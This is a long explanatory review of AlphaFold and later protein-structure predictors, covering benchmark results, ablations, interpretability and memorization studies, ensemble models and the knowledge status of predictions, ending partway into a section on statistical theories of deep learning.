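In CASP14, held in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms over the best-fitting 95 per cent of residues, which is less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms. With all atoms included, the errors were 1.5 and 3.5 ångströms. The comparison covered 87 protein domains and 146 entries. The review *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* lists BAKER, the entry from David Baker's group, as the runner-up in the organizers' ranking, with a summed score of 92.1 against AlphaFold's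 244.0.

AlphaFold's median GDT score was 92.4 overall and 87 for proteins without a known relative. Of roughly 100 targets, only five scored below 70. Bouatta and colleagues note that three of these were parts of larger complexes, so their shapes may depend on the other parts. The other two were compared with structures determined by nuclear magnetic resonance, which may be less accurate than X-ray structures, so the low scores may reflect errors in those structures rather than in the predictions.

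AlphaFold 2 also did well outside the competition. Its median backbone error was 1.46 ångströms on 3,144 chains that were released after its training cut-off and had no close relative among the training structures. These were whole chains, which are harder to predict than single domains because the model must also position the domains correctly relative to one another.

### Simpler models since then

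DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs released AlphaFold 3 in May 2024. It predicts how proteins bind to DNA, drugs and other molecules, and uses diffusion, which turns random noise into coordinates step by step. The same blogger thinks progress has slowed because these problems offer less coevolution to exploit; a drug, for example, has no evolutionary history. Isomorphic's newer system, IsoDDE, roughly doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest cases, but the company has disclosed little about how it works.

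Other researchers have asked how much of AlphaFold's special design is necessary. *SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues at Apple, 2025) uses ordinary transformer blocks, with no alignment, pair table or triangle updates. It gets its information about the sequence from ESM2, a protein language model trained to fill in missing amino acids. On 70 CASP14 proteins, the largest SimpleFold model had a mean TM-score (a measure of overall similarity from 0 to 1) of 0.720, compared with 0.845 for AlphaFold 2. On an easier set of 183 proteins, the difference was much smaller, at 0.837 against 0.863.

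ESMFold, which uses a language model and a pair table but no alignment, scored 0.701 on the CASP14 proteins. A plain architecture like SimpleFold's can therefore match a more specialized one that has similar information about the sequence. Most of the remaining difference from AlphaFold 2 may come from the alignment, although the models also had different training data. Making SimpleFold larger had diminishing returns. Its score rose from 0.611 with 100 million parameters to 0.712 with 1.6 billion, but nearly doubling that size and using more than four times as many training structures added only 0.008.

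In May 2026, Biohub, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's research institute, released ESMFold2. Biohub reports that the model builds on a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences, and that it equals or exceeds AlphaFold 3 at predicting several kinds of complexes. Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian* gives its success rate without an alignment as 50 per cent for antibodies bound to their targets, against 47 for AlphaFold 3. The full model can also use alignments, and Biohub recommends them for difficult proteins. In Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins*, the computational biologist Martin Steinegger asks how well it will do on proteins very different from known ones, which were a weakness of the first ESMFold.

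### A world without folding theory

In *Machine learning meets physics* (2024), Levine and Tu ask how far behind structure prediction would be if nobody had worked on folding computations before AlphaFold. Both physicists were at the University of California, San Diego, in the late 1980s when Terry Sejnowski presented a neural network that predicted helices and sheets. Its results were mediocre, and many in the audience saw no reason to give up traditional methods. Levine and Tu credit the progress over the next thirty years to computing power, methods, data and prior theory.

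The fastest computer of about 1985 performed 1.9 billion operations per second, and the fastest in 2024 performed about 10^18. A calculation that takes the newer machine one second would have taken the older one about 17 years. Machine learning methods also improved greatly, from early work on training networks with several layers to the transformer, which Levine and Tu consider essential to AlphaFold.

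The Protein Data Bank grew from roughly 1,000 structures in 1990 to more than 200,000 at the start of 2024, but the number of known sequences grew much faster. By 2018 the archive held around 140,000 structures, 35 times as many as in 1997, while the largest sequence database that AlphaFold 2 used contained 2.2 billion sequences, 55,000 times as many as the databases of 1997. Most of these sequences had no known structure, but coevolution made them useful. The number of structures has since grown more slowly, to about 240,000 in 2026.

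Levine and Tu say that nobody can know whether earlier theory helped learned models predict structures, but their sense is that it played an important part. They credit theorists with the idea of comparing sequences across species and with building structural data into physical models. They also argue that predicting structures is different from understanding folding, and that minimal frustration and the funnel have proved useful in other areas of biology. Levine is not a neutral judge, since he and Onuchic both belong to the Center for Theoretical Biological Physics.

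The history only partly supports their answer. Statistical physicists provided a good way to separate direct from indirect correlations, but others were working on the same problem with Gaussian graphical models, a standard statistical tool that also involves inverting a correlation matrix. Someone would probably have found a workable method without the physics of magnets, though perhaps later.

The link between physics and transformers is also weaker evidence than it looks. Martin and colleagues show that attention has the same mathematical form as a modern Hopfield network. Such a network replaces a partial pattern x with an average of its stored patterns ξ, each weighted by e^(β x·ξ), where β sets how strongly the best match dominates. The equivalence is real, but researchers discovered it after computer scientists had developed attention for translating languages, so it does not show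 that transformers came from physics.

Physics had a more direct influence through people. Jumper's doctoral work combined a statistical energy function with contacts predicted from coevolution, so he came to DeepMind with experience of both. The world Levine and Tu imagine would also have no CASP, because nobody would have been trying to predict structures. Bouatta and colleagues say a clear measure of success was one of the features that made the problem suitable for DeepMind's methods. Losing CASP's 26 years of blind tests might have delayed AlphaFold more than losing any particular theory.

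Energy landscape theory itself is much less evident in AlphaFold 2. Jumper and his colleagues describe a design based on geometry, evolution and the chemistry of the backbone. It does not maximize TF/TG, use Q or assume a funnel. The design could have been the same if physicists had never proposed minimal frustration.

### The bitter lesson

Some machine learning researchers would expect prior theory to matter little. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Latent Space's *ESM*, published with the release of ESMFold2, applies this argument to proteins. It argues that relying on alignments made AlphaFold 2 effective but limits how well it generalizes. Antibodies, for example, change too fast to have useful alignments.

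Jumper disagrees, and in the 2026 interview he calls AlphaFold 2 "the opposite" of the bitter lesson because the team used a great deal of specialized design to make up for limited data. He says that both versions of AlphaFold learned from exactly the same data, yet the newer one was about 30 GDT points better. He also cites an experiment in which Mohammed AlQuraishi's group retrained AlphaFold 2 on a small part of the Protein Data Bank, and it still beat the first AlphaFold. Jumper concludes that the new ideas were worth 100 times as much data. But he describes the subset both as 1 per cent of the archive and as about 15,000 structures out of 150,000, which is 10 per cent and would make the ideas worth only ten times as much data. Jänes and Beltrao report that when the same group left whole families of proteins out of training, the network could still predict their structures.

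Ablation experiments, which remove parts of a system and measure the effect, give more detail. The figures for the sequence databases come from the 2021 paper, and Jumper gave the other figures from memory in the interview.

| Change to AlphaFold 2 | Loss in GDT points |
|---|---|
| Remove the BFD sequence database | 0.4 |
| Remove the MGnify sequence database | 0.7 |
| Remove both databases | 6.1 |
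| Replace the raw alignment with pairwise correlations | 1 to 2 |
| Remove the attention based on positions in space | 2 to 2.5 |
| Remove that attention and recycling | 12 to 15 |

Removing AlphaFold 2's handling of rotations in space, which many people credited for its success, eliminated less than a tenth of its 30-point improvement over the first AlphaFold. Losses were much larger when two parts were removed together. Removing both databases caused a loss more than five times the sum of the losses from removing each one alone. Jumper explains that the team had solved most problems in two ways, so one part could make up for the loss of another. Small losses in single ablations therefore do not show that specialized design was unimportant. Even the largest ablation eliminated only about half of the improvement.

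Jumper's claim that the two versions had equal data may hold for the experimental structures, but AlphaFold 2 also trained on its own predictions and scored 6.1 points lower without the two large sequence collections. Some of the 30 points could therefore come from more data rather than better design.

The small loss from using pairwise correlations is good evidence that coevolution research was valuable. AlphaFold 2 could read whole alignments, but most of what it needed was already in the kind of statistics that direct coupling analysis uses. Jumper's team took this as a reason to simplify. In AlphaFold 3, they improved performance by cutting back the processing of alignments, and they also dropped the special treatment of rotations. So even by Jumper's account, some of the specialized design was only temporarily useful. In an earlier experiment, the team deleted a set of convolutional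 layers without replacing them, and the network became more accurate.

SimpleFold and ESMFold2 are the best evidence for the bitter lesson so far, but neither is a clean test of it. SimpleFold's largest version was trained on about 9 million structures. Only about 160,000 of these came from experiments, and AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold predicted the rest. Latent Space acknowledges in a footnote that the ESM training data also include structures from AlphaFold 2, so ESMFold2 is partly a distillation of AlphaFold 2 and depends indirectly on alignments. A fairer test would be to train a general-purpose model only on protein sequences and experimental structures, and check whether it could match AlphaFold 2.

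## What did AlphaFold learn about folding, and what did it leave unexplained?

AlphaFold 2's training data did not include how a protein chain moves, how long it takes to fold or how much more stable one shape is than another. The network might still have learned some of this implicitly, since the contacts that hold a fold together also affect how the protein evolves. Researchers have looked for this information by having AlphaFold score candidate structures, comparing its intermediate output with folding experiments, and altering its inputs and weights.

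### Scoring candidate structures

Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, proposed that AlphaFold 2 uses the alignment to search for the right fold and then refines it with something like a learned energy function. To test this, they removed the alignment and gave AlphaFold a candidate structure, called a decoy, as a template. They blanked out the template's sequence and cut off most of each side chain, so that the template conveyed a shape but not its sequence. AlphaFold then produced its own structure and two confidence scores, pLDDT and an estimate of the overall TM-score. Roney and Ovchinnikov multiplied these scores by the similarity between the decoy and AlphaFold's output, so a decoy scored highly if AlphaFold kept its shape and gave the result high confidence scores.

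The test used 133 proteins with thousands of decoys each. On average, the rank correlation between AlphaFold's score for a decoy and the decoy's true similarity to the native structure was 0.925, compared with 0.831 for DeepAccNet, a network built for this task, and 0.760 for Rosetta's energy function. Yet when AlphaFold predicted these proteins' structures without an alignment or template, its average TM-score was only 0.408, so it could identify good structures that it failed to find itself. AlphaFold also outperformed every entrant in a similar contest at CASP14, where the targets were newer than its training data.

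An experiment by Roney and Ovchinnikov suggests that search was part of the difficulty. They linked two copies of AlphaFold, one to generate shapes and one to score how well the target sequence fitted them, and repeatedly adjusted the first copy's input to raise the second copy's score. For 50 of 123 proteins, this raised the TM-score by more than 0.1 compared with running AlphaFold on the sequence alone. For some others, the search got stuck on a poor structure with low confidence.

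Roney and Ovchinnikov use "energy" loosely, to mean a function that is best near the native structure and generally tracks how likely a sequence is to adopt a shape, rather than thermodynamic free energy. The difference matters because a rank correlation depends only on order. Suppose four shapes have true energies of 0, 1, 5 and 6 kilocalories per mole, and a score ranks them perfectly but places them at 0, 4, 4.5 and 10. At room temperature, the true gap of 1 between the first two shapes makes the first about five times as likely as the second, but the score's gap of 4, read as an energy, would make it about 800 times as likely.

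### Proteins with two folds

Fold-switching proteins can be used to test whether the learned score gets such differences right. In these proteins, the same or nearly the same sequence has two native states with different helices and sheets. In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (2024), Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues examined 92 of them. The version of AlphaFold 2 they used had probably been trained on both structures of each protein.

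They counted a success only when a method produced both folds:

| Method | Successes out of 92 |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, standard settings | 11 |
| AlphaFold 2, version for complexes | 12 |
| AlphaFold 3 | 7 |
| SPEACH_AF, which masks parts of the alignment | 7 |
| AF-cluster, which splits the alignment into groups of similar sequences | 18 |
| All methods together | 32 |

Reaching the combined total took more than 280,000 predicted structures. Missing evidence explains only some of the failures. An earlier analysis had found signs of coevolution for both folds in the alignments of 56 of the proteins, but AlphaFold 2 missed a fold in 35 of them.

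Chakravarty and colleagues then applied Roney and Ovchinnikov's scoring method to 76 of the proteins, with each protein's two folds as the candidates. The more stable fold got the better score half the time, which is no better than chance. This is a much harder test than ranking decoys, because both candidates are real structures of the protein. Many of these proteins also switch folds when they bind a partner, and the test left out the partners. The result is therefore consistent with the correlation of 0.925, but it shows that a score can separate good structures from bad ones without measuring which of two good structures is more stable.

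AlphaFold's confidence scores were also misleading for these proteins. About 30 per cent of AF-cluster's structures matched neither known fold, compared with nearly 70 per cent of its highest-ranked structures.

The best evidence of memorization comes from RfaH, a bacterial protein whose end section can form either a bundle of helices or a sheet. A fast implementation of AlphaFold 2 predicted the sheet on its first pass. As the network recycled its output, the section became increasingly helical, although the alignment from each step gave a sheet when the researchers ran it without recycling. When they entered only the end section's sequence, with no alignment or recycling, all 25 predictions were helical, but in experiments the isolated section folds into a sheet. The helical form was probably in the training data as part of the whole protein, so the network seems to have associated the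 sequence with a stored shape.

Among seven proteins outside the training data, the methods reliably found the alternative fold of only one, the closest relative of the known protein RfaH. The sample is small, and five of the seven are relatives of RfaH. Another of the seven is BCCIPα, a human protein whose sequence is 80 per cent identical to BCCIPβ's but whose known structure is completely different. AlphaFold predicted BCCIPβ's structure for it. This may not be a simple error, since experimenters have determined BCCIPα's structure only when it is attached to another protein.

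Memorization cannot explain all of AlphaFold's success. Retrained versions of the network could predict the structures of whole protein families left out of their training. The low score of 0.408 that Roney and Ovchinnikov reported without alignments is further evidence, because a network that had memorized the structure for each sequence should have reproduced the structures from the sequences alone.

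### Looking for a folding route

*Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* (Outeiral, Nissley and Deane, 2022) examined whether the intermediate structures that prediction programs generate resemble those of a folding protein. The researchers modified seven programs to record these structures, and ran most of them 200 times on each of 170 proteins. AlphaFold 2 normally gives coordinates only at the end of a pass, but DeepMind had trained extra copies of the structure module to read coordinates from each Evoformer block. It supplied one trajectory of these intermediate structures for each protein.

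Experiments had shown that 90 of the proteins fold all-or-none and 80 go through intermediates. Outeiral and colleagues classified each trajectory by whether its native contacts formed in one burst or several. A classifier that used only chain length was right 66 per cent of the time, averaged over the two groups. AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold, a network that also predicts coordinates directly from an alignment, each managed about 61 per cent. All seven modified programs did better than chance, but none did significantly better than the chain-length classifier.

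The programs were no better at predicting folding speed. Outeiral and colleagues compared the point in the trajectory where folding began with the measured folding rate for 79 all-or-none proteins. AlphaFold 2's correlation was −0.23. The negative sign is expected, since later folding should go with slower folding, but the correlation is too weak to be significant with one trajectory per protein. Chain length again predicted the rate better than any of the seven programs.

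The programs predicted folding intermediates even less well. Hydrogen exchange experiments had shown which parts of 11 proteins fold first. RoseTTAFold identified the contacts in these intermediates with 45 per cent accuracy, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. AlphaFold 2 was compared with the experiments on nine proteins, and for seven of them the overlap was only about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. About 30 to 40 per cent of its intermediate structures also had atoms that were impossibly close together.

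These results show that we cannot read a protein's folding route from AlphaFold's successive layers. They are weaker evidence about what its weights contain, because a layer is a step in a calculation and need not correspond to a moment in folding. For example, AlphaFold's structure module starts with every residue at the same point, which no real chain does. Outeiral and colleagues also acknowledge that the experimental labels are uncertain, since a protein's route can depend on temperature and acidity.

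A later study by Chang and Perez got a more favourable result. *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes* (Mehta, 2026) reports that they ran AlphaFold 2 without alignments or templates and obtained intermediates consistent with folding experiments and earlier simulations. The earlier result may have been less favourable because an alignment leads the network to the right fold so early that the remaining steps contain little information about folding.

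### Weakening the weights

Mehta, an independent researcher in India, changed the network itself. The method replaces each table of weights W in a chosen set of Evoformer blocks with

W′ = λ G(W)

where G averages each weight slightly with its neighbours and λ shrinks them all. In the main experiments λ was 0.75, and the shrinking accounted for more than 99 per cent of the change. Mehta altered the first block, then the first two, and so on up to all 48, using a small alignment so that the weights would have more influence on the result.

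The main test protein was ubiquitin, which has 76 residues and a well-studied folding process. With 4 to 20 blocks altered, the predicted structure stayed within 0.85 ångströms of the experimental one. Beyond about 22 blocks, it began to break down. Mehta divided the native contacts into three groups taken from the folding literature and recorded when each group broke, meaning that it lost half its contacts. In all 84 settings strong enough to break all three groups, the contacts around a short helix and loop broke first. The folding nucleus broke last in 67 of these settings and tied for last in the other 17. Experiments had already established this order of stability.

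Random changes of the same size did not have this effect. They broke the chain into pieces in 80 per cent of runs. The shrinking method did so in 18 per cent, and the damage was usually a single stretched bond.

Mehta also plotted over 900,000 of the structures by Q and by their distance from the native structure. These structures covered 72.6 per cent of the region that millisecond simulations of ubiquitin had visited at 390 K. This is less impressive than the order in which contacts broke. Some overlap is to be expected, because any gradual loss of native structure lowers Q and increases the distance.

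Some features of the response clearly come from the network, not ubiquitin. Altering the first three blocks wrecked the structure, but altering the first two or four did not. When almost all the blocks were weakened equally, the structure partly recovered. Mehta accepts that the network may just fail smoothly, and that it may have memorized ubiquitin, which is very common in the Protein Data Bank. The order in which contacts broke also matches their stability in the folded protein, which is different from how they form.

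Results for two other proteins suggest limits to what AlphaFold learned. KaiB, from the biological clock of certain bacteria, switches between two folds, one of which AlphaFold 2 normally misses. Of 71,775 structures from all five trained versions of the network, only 31 passed the threshold for similarity to the missed fold, and Mehta judged that none of these really had it. As the network weakened, its predicted structures unfolded instead of switching to the other fold. For α-synuclein, which has no fixed fold, the five versions gave five different sets of shapes, whose average size varied about six times as much between versions as it did for ubiquitin.

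### Physically impossible inputs

Another way to test whether a model has learned physics is to remove the physical reason for its prediction. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* did this with the enzyme CDK2 and ATP, the small molecule that cells use as fuel. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged residues help hold it in the enzyme's binding site. The experimenters replaced every residue in the site with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which has no charge. This removed the main forces that would hold ATP there, but AlphaFold 3 and three similar models still placed it in the site in much the same way. AlphaFold 3, which had been accurate to 0.2 ångströms with the natural sequence, lost some precision.

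According to the review *Beyond rigid docking*, Masters and colleagues also filled the binding site with bulky residues or introduced residues that should repel the molecule. AlphaFold 3 still placed the molecule in nearly the same position and often gave high confidence to physically implausible structures. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, published in June 2026, raises a similar concern about how the models respond to changes in the protein itself and about using them in protein design.

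An unchanged prediction can be correct. Bowman notes that AlphaFold often predicts the same structure after a single mutation, but that experimental structures of such variants are often indistinguishable too. Removing a whole binding site is a much more extreme change, so an unchanged prediction in that case is good evidence that the models' placement of ATP depends heavily on having seen similar complexes in training.

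### Chemistry inside the network

Some interpretability research favours the idea that these networks use real chemistry. In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) studied ESMFold, Boltz-1 (similar to AlphaFold 3) and OpenFold (an open reimplementation of AlphaFold 2). Each model has a folding trunk, a stack of blocks that updates one table about single residues and another about pairs of residues.

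Lu and colleagues first used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a network into another. They copied values from a protein with a hairpin, two neighbouring strands joined by a tight turn, into the region where a second protein had helices, and also did the reverse. In about 10,000 trials on ESMFold, copying both the single-residue table and the pair table throughout the trunk transferred the new shape about 40 per cent of the time. They then repeated the successful cases, copying only one table at one block. Copying the single-residue table worked mainly in the first eight blocks, while copying the pair table worked from about block 25 onwards, with its peak near block 35 in ESMFold and OpenFold.

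To find out what the early blocks contribute, they computed a "charge direction" by subtracting the average internal values for negatively charged residues from those for positively charged ones. They added this direction to one helix and subtracted it from the next, which made the network treat the two as oppositely charged. In all three models, some of these pairs turned into hairpins. As a check, they gave the two strands of existing hairpins the same charge in ESMFold, and the strands moved about 10 ångströms further apart, consistent with electrical repulsion.

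By the late blocks, the pair table resembled a map of distances, and a linear formula could recover the distance between two residues from it with an R² of about 0.9. Changing the table's values along the direction given by this formula also produced hairpins. Lu and colleagues could also use a linear formula to convert one model's pair table into another's and substitute it, so the three networks seem to have learned similar internal representations.

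*Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to ESMFold's trunk. Sparse autoencoders are networks that break internal values down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Earlier work had applied them to the protein language model that feeds ESMFold. The trunk is more relevant to folding because its pair table contains structural information that the language model lacks.

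The experiments with charge are strong evidence because they change the prediction in the expected direction. But they cover only helices and hairpins, and they do not show that charge outweighs other cues. Boltz-1 was also one of the four models that kept ATP in place after the charged residues were removed, so the same network can respond to charge in one setting and follow a familiar pattern from its training in another.

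### Good scores without a route

Most of these findings are compatible if AlphaFold learned how well a structure suits a sequence but not how many other structures compete with it. A score that improves as a structure gets closer to the native one resembles the energy term in energy landscape theory, and it is enough to rank decoys. But the barrier to folding also depends on the entropy term, which reflects how many shapes the chain can take. AlphaFold's score does not count those shapes, so it may give little information about how fast a protein folds or by what route.

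The score also lacks an accurate difference in free energy between two deep valleys, which is needed to model fold-switching proteins. AlphaFold's training data could show that both valleys exist, but not how often the protein occupies each. Bowman points out that the number of structures in the Protein Data Bank does not reflect those frequencies. A shape may appear there many times because it crystallizes easily or because many groups study it.

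### Models of whole ensembles

Newer models are designed to learn the probabilities directly. The best known is BioEmu, from Microsoft Research, which produces many structures of a protein in roughly the proportions in which they should occur. *Seek and You Shall Fold* (2025) describes its three stages of training. BioEmu learned first from structures in AlphaFold's database and then from more than 200 milliseconds of simulated molecular motion. Finally, its developers adjusted it to match laboratory measurements of protein stability.

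BioEmu's main advantage is speed. *Assessing the Performance of BioEmu in Understanding Protein Dynamics* estimates that an ordinary simulation of a microsecond to a millisecond takes 10^9 to 10^12 steps. BioEmu skips these steps and can produce thousands of independent structures per hour on one graphics processor, according to *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*. The same review explains that BioEmu's reported accuracy of about 1 kilocalorie per mole applies to the relative free energies of long-lived states in simulations and to the effect of single mutations on stability. It does not apply to folding rates. Even where it applies, an error of that size changes a state's probability about fivefold.

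*Protein Language Model Embeddings Improve Generalization of Implicit Transfer Operators* (2026) introduced PLaTITO, which did better than BioEmu on the fast-folding proteins that Lindorff-Larsen and his colleagues had simulated. PLaTITO also needed substantially less training data and computing power.

*BioEmu2* (Gastegger, Foster and colleagues, November 2026) extended the approach to complexes with DNA, drugs and other molecules. The model can also take a structure and predict what it might look like after a chosen time. Compared with simulations, its free-energy errors were 0.7 to 1.2 kilocalories per mole among the states it reached. But for single proteins and protein complexes, it reached only about half of the states the simulations had found. The first BioEmu is still better for single proteins, probably because BioEmu2 has not yet had the final adjustment to stability measurements.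 Gastegger and colleagues call BioEmu2's predictions of slow motions experimental.

These models contain more physics than AlphaFold mainly because their training data contain more. Each simulation relies on an energy function that people wrote, and a model trained on the results will tend to inherit that function's errors. *Expanding Protein Structure Prediction into Conformational State Space* (2026) adds that a wrong starting structure can make the whole predicted ensemble wrong. Such errors are hard to check for. *AI-based Methods for Simulating, Sampling, and Predicting Protein Ensembles* (2025) reports that researchers have not agreed on how to measure success, and that reliable ensembles for comparison are hard to obtain. According to Bowman, there is no archive of ensembles comparable to the Protein Data Bank, partly because experimental methods differ too much to share one format.

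A reliable successor to AlphaFold could eventually predict folding routes and rates, which AlphaFold's intermediate structures did not. People would still have to find the patterns in its output, as Best, Hummer and Eaton did when they used Q to analyse atom-by-atom simulations.

### Is prediction enough?

In *Protein folds vs. protein folding*, Chen, Hassan and colleagues (2022) argue that AlphaFold predicts folds without explaining folding. The 24 signatories include Robert Jernigan, who helped develop the early contact energies. They compare using AlphaFold to skipping to the last scene of a film, which reveals the ending but not the reasons for it. They also compare AlphaFold to Mendeleev's periodic table, which set out a pattern among the elements long before quantum mechanics explained it. On this view, recognizing patterns is a normal step toward a physical theory.

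The comparison with Mendeleev is reasonable as history but generous to AlphaFold 2, whose pattern is spread over 93 million parameters and is harder to read than the one chemists saw in the periodic table.

Chen and colleagues call the mechanism of folding perhaps the most significant unsolved problem where chemistry meets biology, but Schafer and colleagues thought in 2013 that the fundamental questions about how small proteins fold were settled. Much of this disagreement is about what needs explaining. Energy landscape theory explains why evolved chains can fold quickly. Chen and colleagues want a theory that also derives a protein's structure from its sequence using physics and chemistry.

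A folded backbone has to satisfy its hydrogen bonds, which it can do mainly by forming helices and sheets. Lysozyme has about ten such segments, and if each is either a helix or a strand, there are 2^10, or 1,024, combinations, not counting the turns between them. One estimate is that a protein domain has no more than about 10,000 possible scaffolds. This makes the search far smaller than the one Levinthal described, but it doesn't determine which scaffold a given sequence will adopt.

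For many purposes, people needed the structure itself. The 2024 Nobel committee, quoted in Zakharova's *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, described the 50-year-old problem as "predicting proteins' complex structures". Drug researchers often build on a structure from AlphaFold's database without first checking it by experiment. Chen and colleagues grant that an AI prediction may be enough for a project that needs only a structure.

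Bowman thinks that calling the problem solved could discourage further work. He compares AlphaFold to the first commercial airline flight in 1914, which carried one passenger across part of Florida. Even drug design often needs more than one structure per protein. Bowman's group estimated that at least half of 5,000 proteins thought to lack a suitable pocket for a drug have one that opens as the protein moves. The limitation is real, though Bowman has an interest in stressing it because he runs a large project that simulates protein motion.

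Philosophers have asked a different question, whether a prediction that nobody can explain counts as scientific knowledge. Zakharova sets out three claims that each seem plausible but cannot all be true:

- AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge.
- An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
- Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque, meaning that no human knows the relevant principle or has any way to reach it.

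Someone who insists on observation would give up the first claim and say that a predicted structure becomes knowledge when an experiment confirms it. Zakharova considers a guru who has an excellent record of predicting Nobel-winning discoveries, but whom nobody would credit with making them. Zakharova nevertheless keeps the first two claims and rejects the third. Following the philosopher Alexander Bird, Zakharova treats scientific knowledge as belonging to the scientific community and defines it by its role in research. On this view, AlphaFold's implicit principles can count as knowledge even if no individual understands them.

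This argument depends on AlphaFold's predictions being trustworthy, and in tests their reliability has varied with the type of protein. AlphaFold has an excellent record on ordinary, single-fold proteins. For fold-switching proteins, however, Chakravarty and colleagues found that an average of 43 per cent of its confident predictions resembled neither known structure. Users therefore need to know which kind of protein they are dealing with, and they can't always tell from the confidence score.

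Structure-prediction networks may also be less opaque than Zakharova assumes. Lu and colleagues found representations of charge and distance inside three of them and changed the predicted shape by altering those representations, so humans have some access to what the networks learned. But biochemists already knew that charge and distance matter, and nobody has yet extracted a new general principle of folding from AlphaFold.

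## What can statistical theories of trained networks predict?

A statistical theory of neural networks predicts their average or large-scale properties from their architecture, data and training rule. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory is emerging. They call it learning mechanics, by analogy with the branches of physics that describe motion.

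A network passes its input through layers of simple units called neurons, and numerical weights set how strongly each neuron influences the next layer. Training usually starts from random weights. The loss is a number that measures the network's error on example data. Gradient descent repeatedly changes every weight by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets the size of the steps.

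Theorists know all of these ingredients exactly and can record every weight at every step, advantages that protein theorists in 1987 did not have. Simon and colleagues think the main obstacle is complexity. Billions of weights affect one another during training, and nobody has a simple description of the data. They therefore aim to predict averages over many weights or examples, such as the loss on new data, and care more about the typical case than about worst-case guarantees.

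Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, review the same field using analogies between neural networks and physical systems. The loss corresponds to energy, the weights to the microscopic parts of a physical system, and the randomness in training to temperature. A network with very many weights is like a system with very many particles, because in both, fluctuations cancel and averages become reliable.

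### When a network learns each pattern

*Neural networks* (2023), a review, describes the gold standard as an exact solution for how error falls during training, for any depth of network and any data. Theorists have such solutions for linear networks, which only multiply and add. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the case of two layers of weights. The input passes through one table of weights and then another:

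y = W₂W₁x

Multiplying by two tables has the same effect as multiplying by a single table, so the second layer doesn't let the network compute anything new. But it changes how the network learns, because the size of the weights in each layer affects how fast the other layer changes.

The data enter the theory as a table of correlations between inputs and outputs. A standard method, singular value decomposition, splits this table into patterns. Each pattern links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs and has a strength s. In data about living things, for example, a strong pattern might separate animals from plants and a weaker one might separate birds from fish.

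Let a be the strength with which the network currently represents a pattern. It is the product of the pattern's weights in the two layers, and gradient descent changes it at the rate

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

with time measured in units of one over the learning rate. While a is tiny, it grows exponentially but from almost nothing. As it approaches s, the growth stops. If a starts at a₀, the network has learned half of the pattern at about

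t = ln(s/a₀) / (2s)

With a₀ = 0.001, a pattern of strength 4 takes ln(4000)/8, or 1.0 units of time, and a pattern of strength 1 takes ln(1000)/2, or 3.5. The full solution shows how abrupt the learning is:

| Time | Learned, strength 4 | Learned, strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.3% |
| 1.0 | 43% | 0.7% |
| 1.5 | 98% | 2% |
| 3.5 | 100% | 52% |
| 5.0 | 100% | 96% |

A network with only one layer of weights would reach the halfway point for both patterns at time 0.7, approximately. The second layer therefore causes the long plateaus and determines the order in which the patterns appear.

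The solution assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, that the training steps are very small, and that the patterns do not start out competing for the same hidden neurons (those between input and output). Saxe and colleagues tested it on networks that started with small random weights and learned 32 items with 1,000 features each. The solution was a reasonable approximation, even for a network with nonlinear neurons, although they warned that this probably depends on the task.

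The theory predicts when the network will learn each pattern, but it needs the patterns as input, just as the folding theory needs a list of native contacts to define Q. It also does not predict which hidden neurons will represent a pattern. That depends on the starting weights, and many different assignments work equally well.

Researchers often see that nonlinear networks also learn simpler functions first. Simon and colleagues report that some nonlinear cases are solvable too, usually with artificial data, but that no unified framework covers them.

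### Infinitely wide networks

Physicists often simplify a system by treating it as infinitely large. The ideal gas law comes from a limit of infinitely many particles, but it works well for a real container of gas. Theorists simplify a neural network in the same way by letting its width, the number of neurons in each hidden layer, go to infinity. They can then describe the neurons as a population without tracking each one.

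Training depends on how strongly theorists scale down the last layer as the width grows. If they scale it by one over the square root of the width, the network enters the lazy regime. Each weight barely moves, but there are so many weights that the output still changes as much as it needs to. The mathematics is then simple enough to predict the expected error on new data. However, the hidden neurons keep responding to the same things as they did at random initialization. Practical networks adapt their hidden neurons to the data, and the lazy theory often overestimates how many examples they need.

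If theorists scale the last layer by one over the width itself, the weights have to move much further and the hidden neurons adapt. This is called the rich regime.

The same difference appears in small networks. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate a network with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and gathered around the directions of the smaller network's three neurons. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

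Many theorists assume that a practical network is a noisy, finite approximation to an infinite one. Simon and colleagues call this the discretization hypothesis. They acknowledge that nobody has proved it or even stated it precisely, but they say that refuting it would require showing that finite size brings a general benefit that nothing else can provide.

### Carrying learning rates to larger networks

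The theory of wide networks has had a clear practical success in choosing learning rates. A poor learning rate can ruin training, but trying many rates on a model with billions of weights is too expensive. Engineers would like to find the best rate on a small model and reuse it on the large one.

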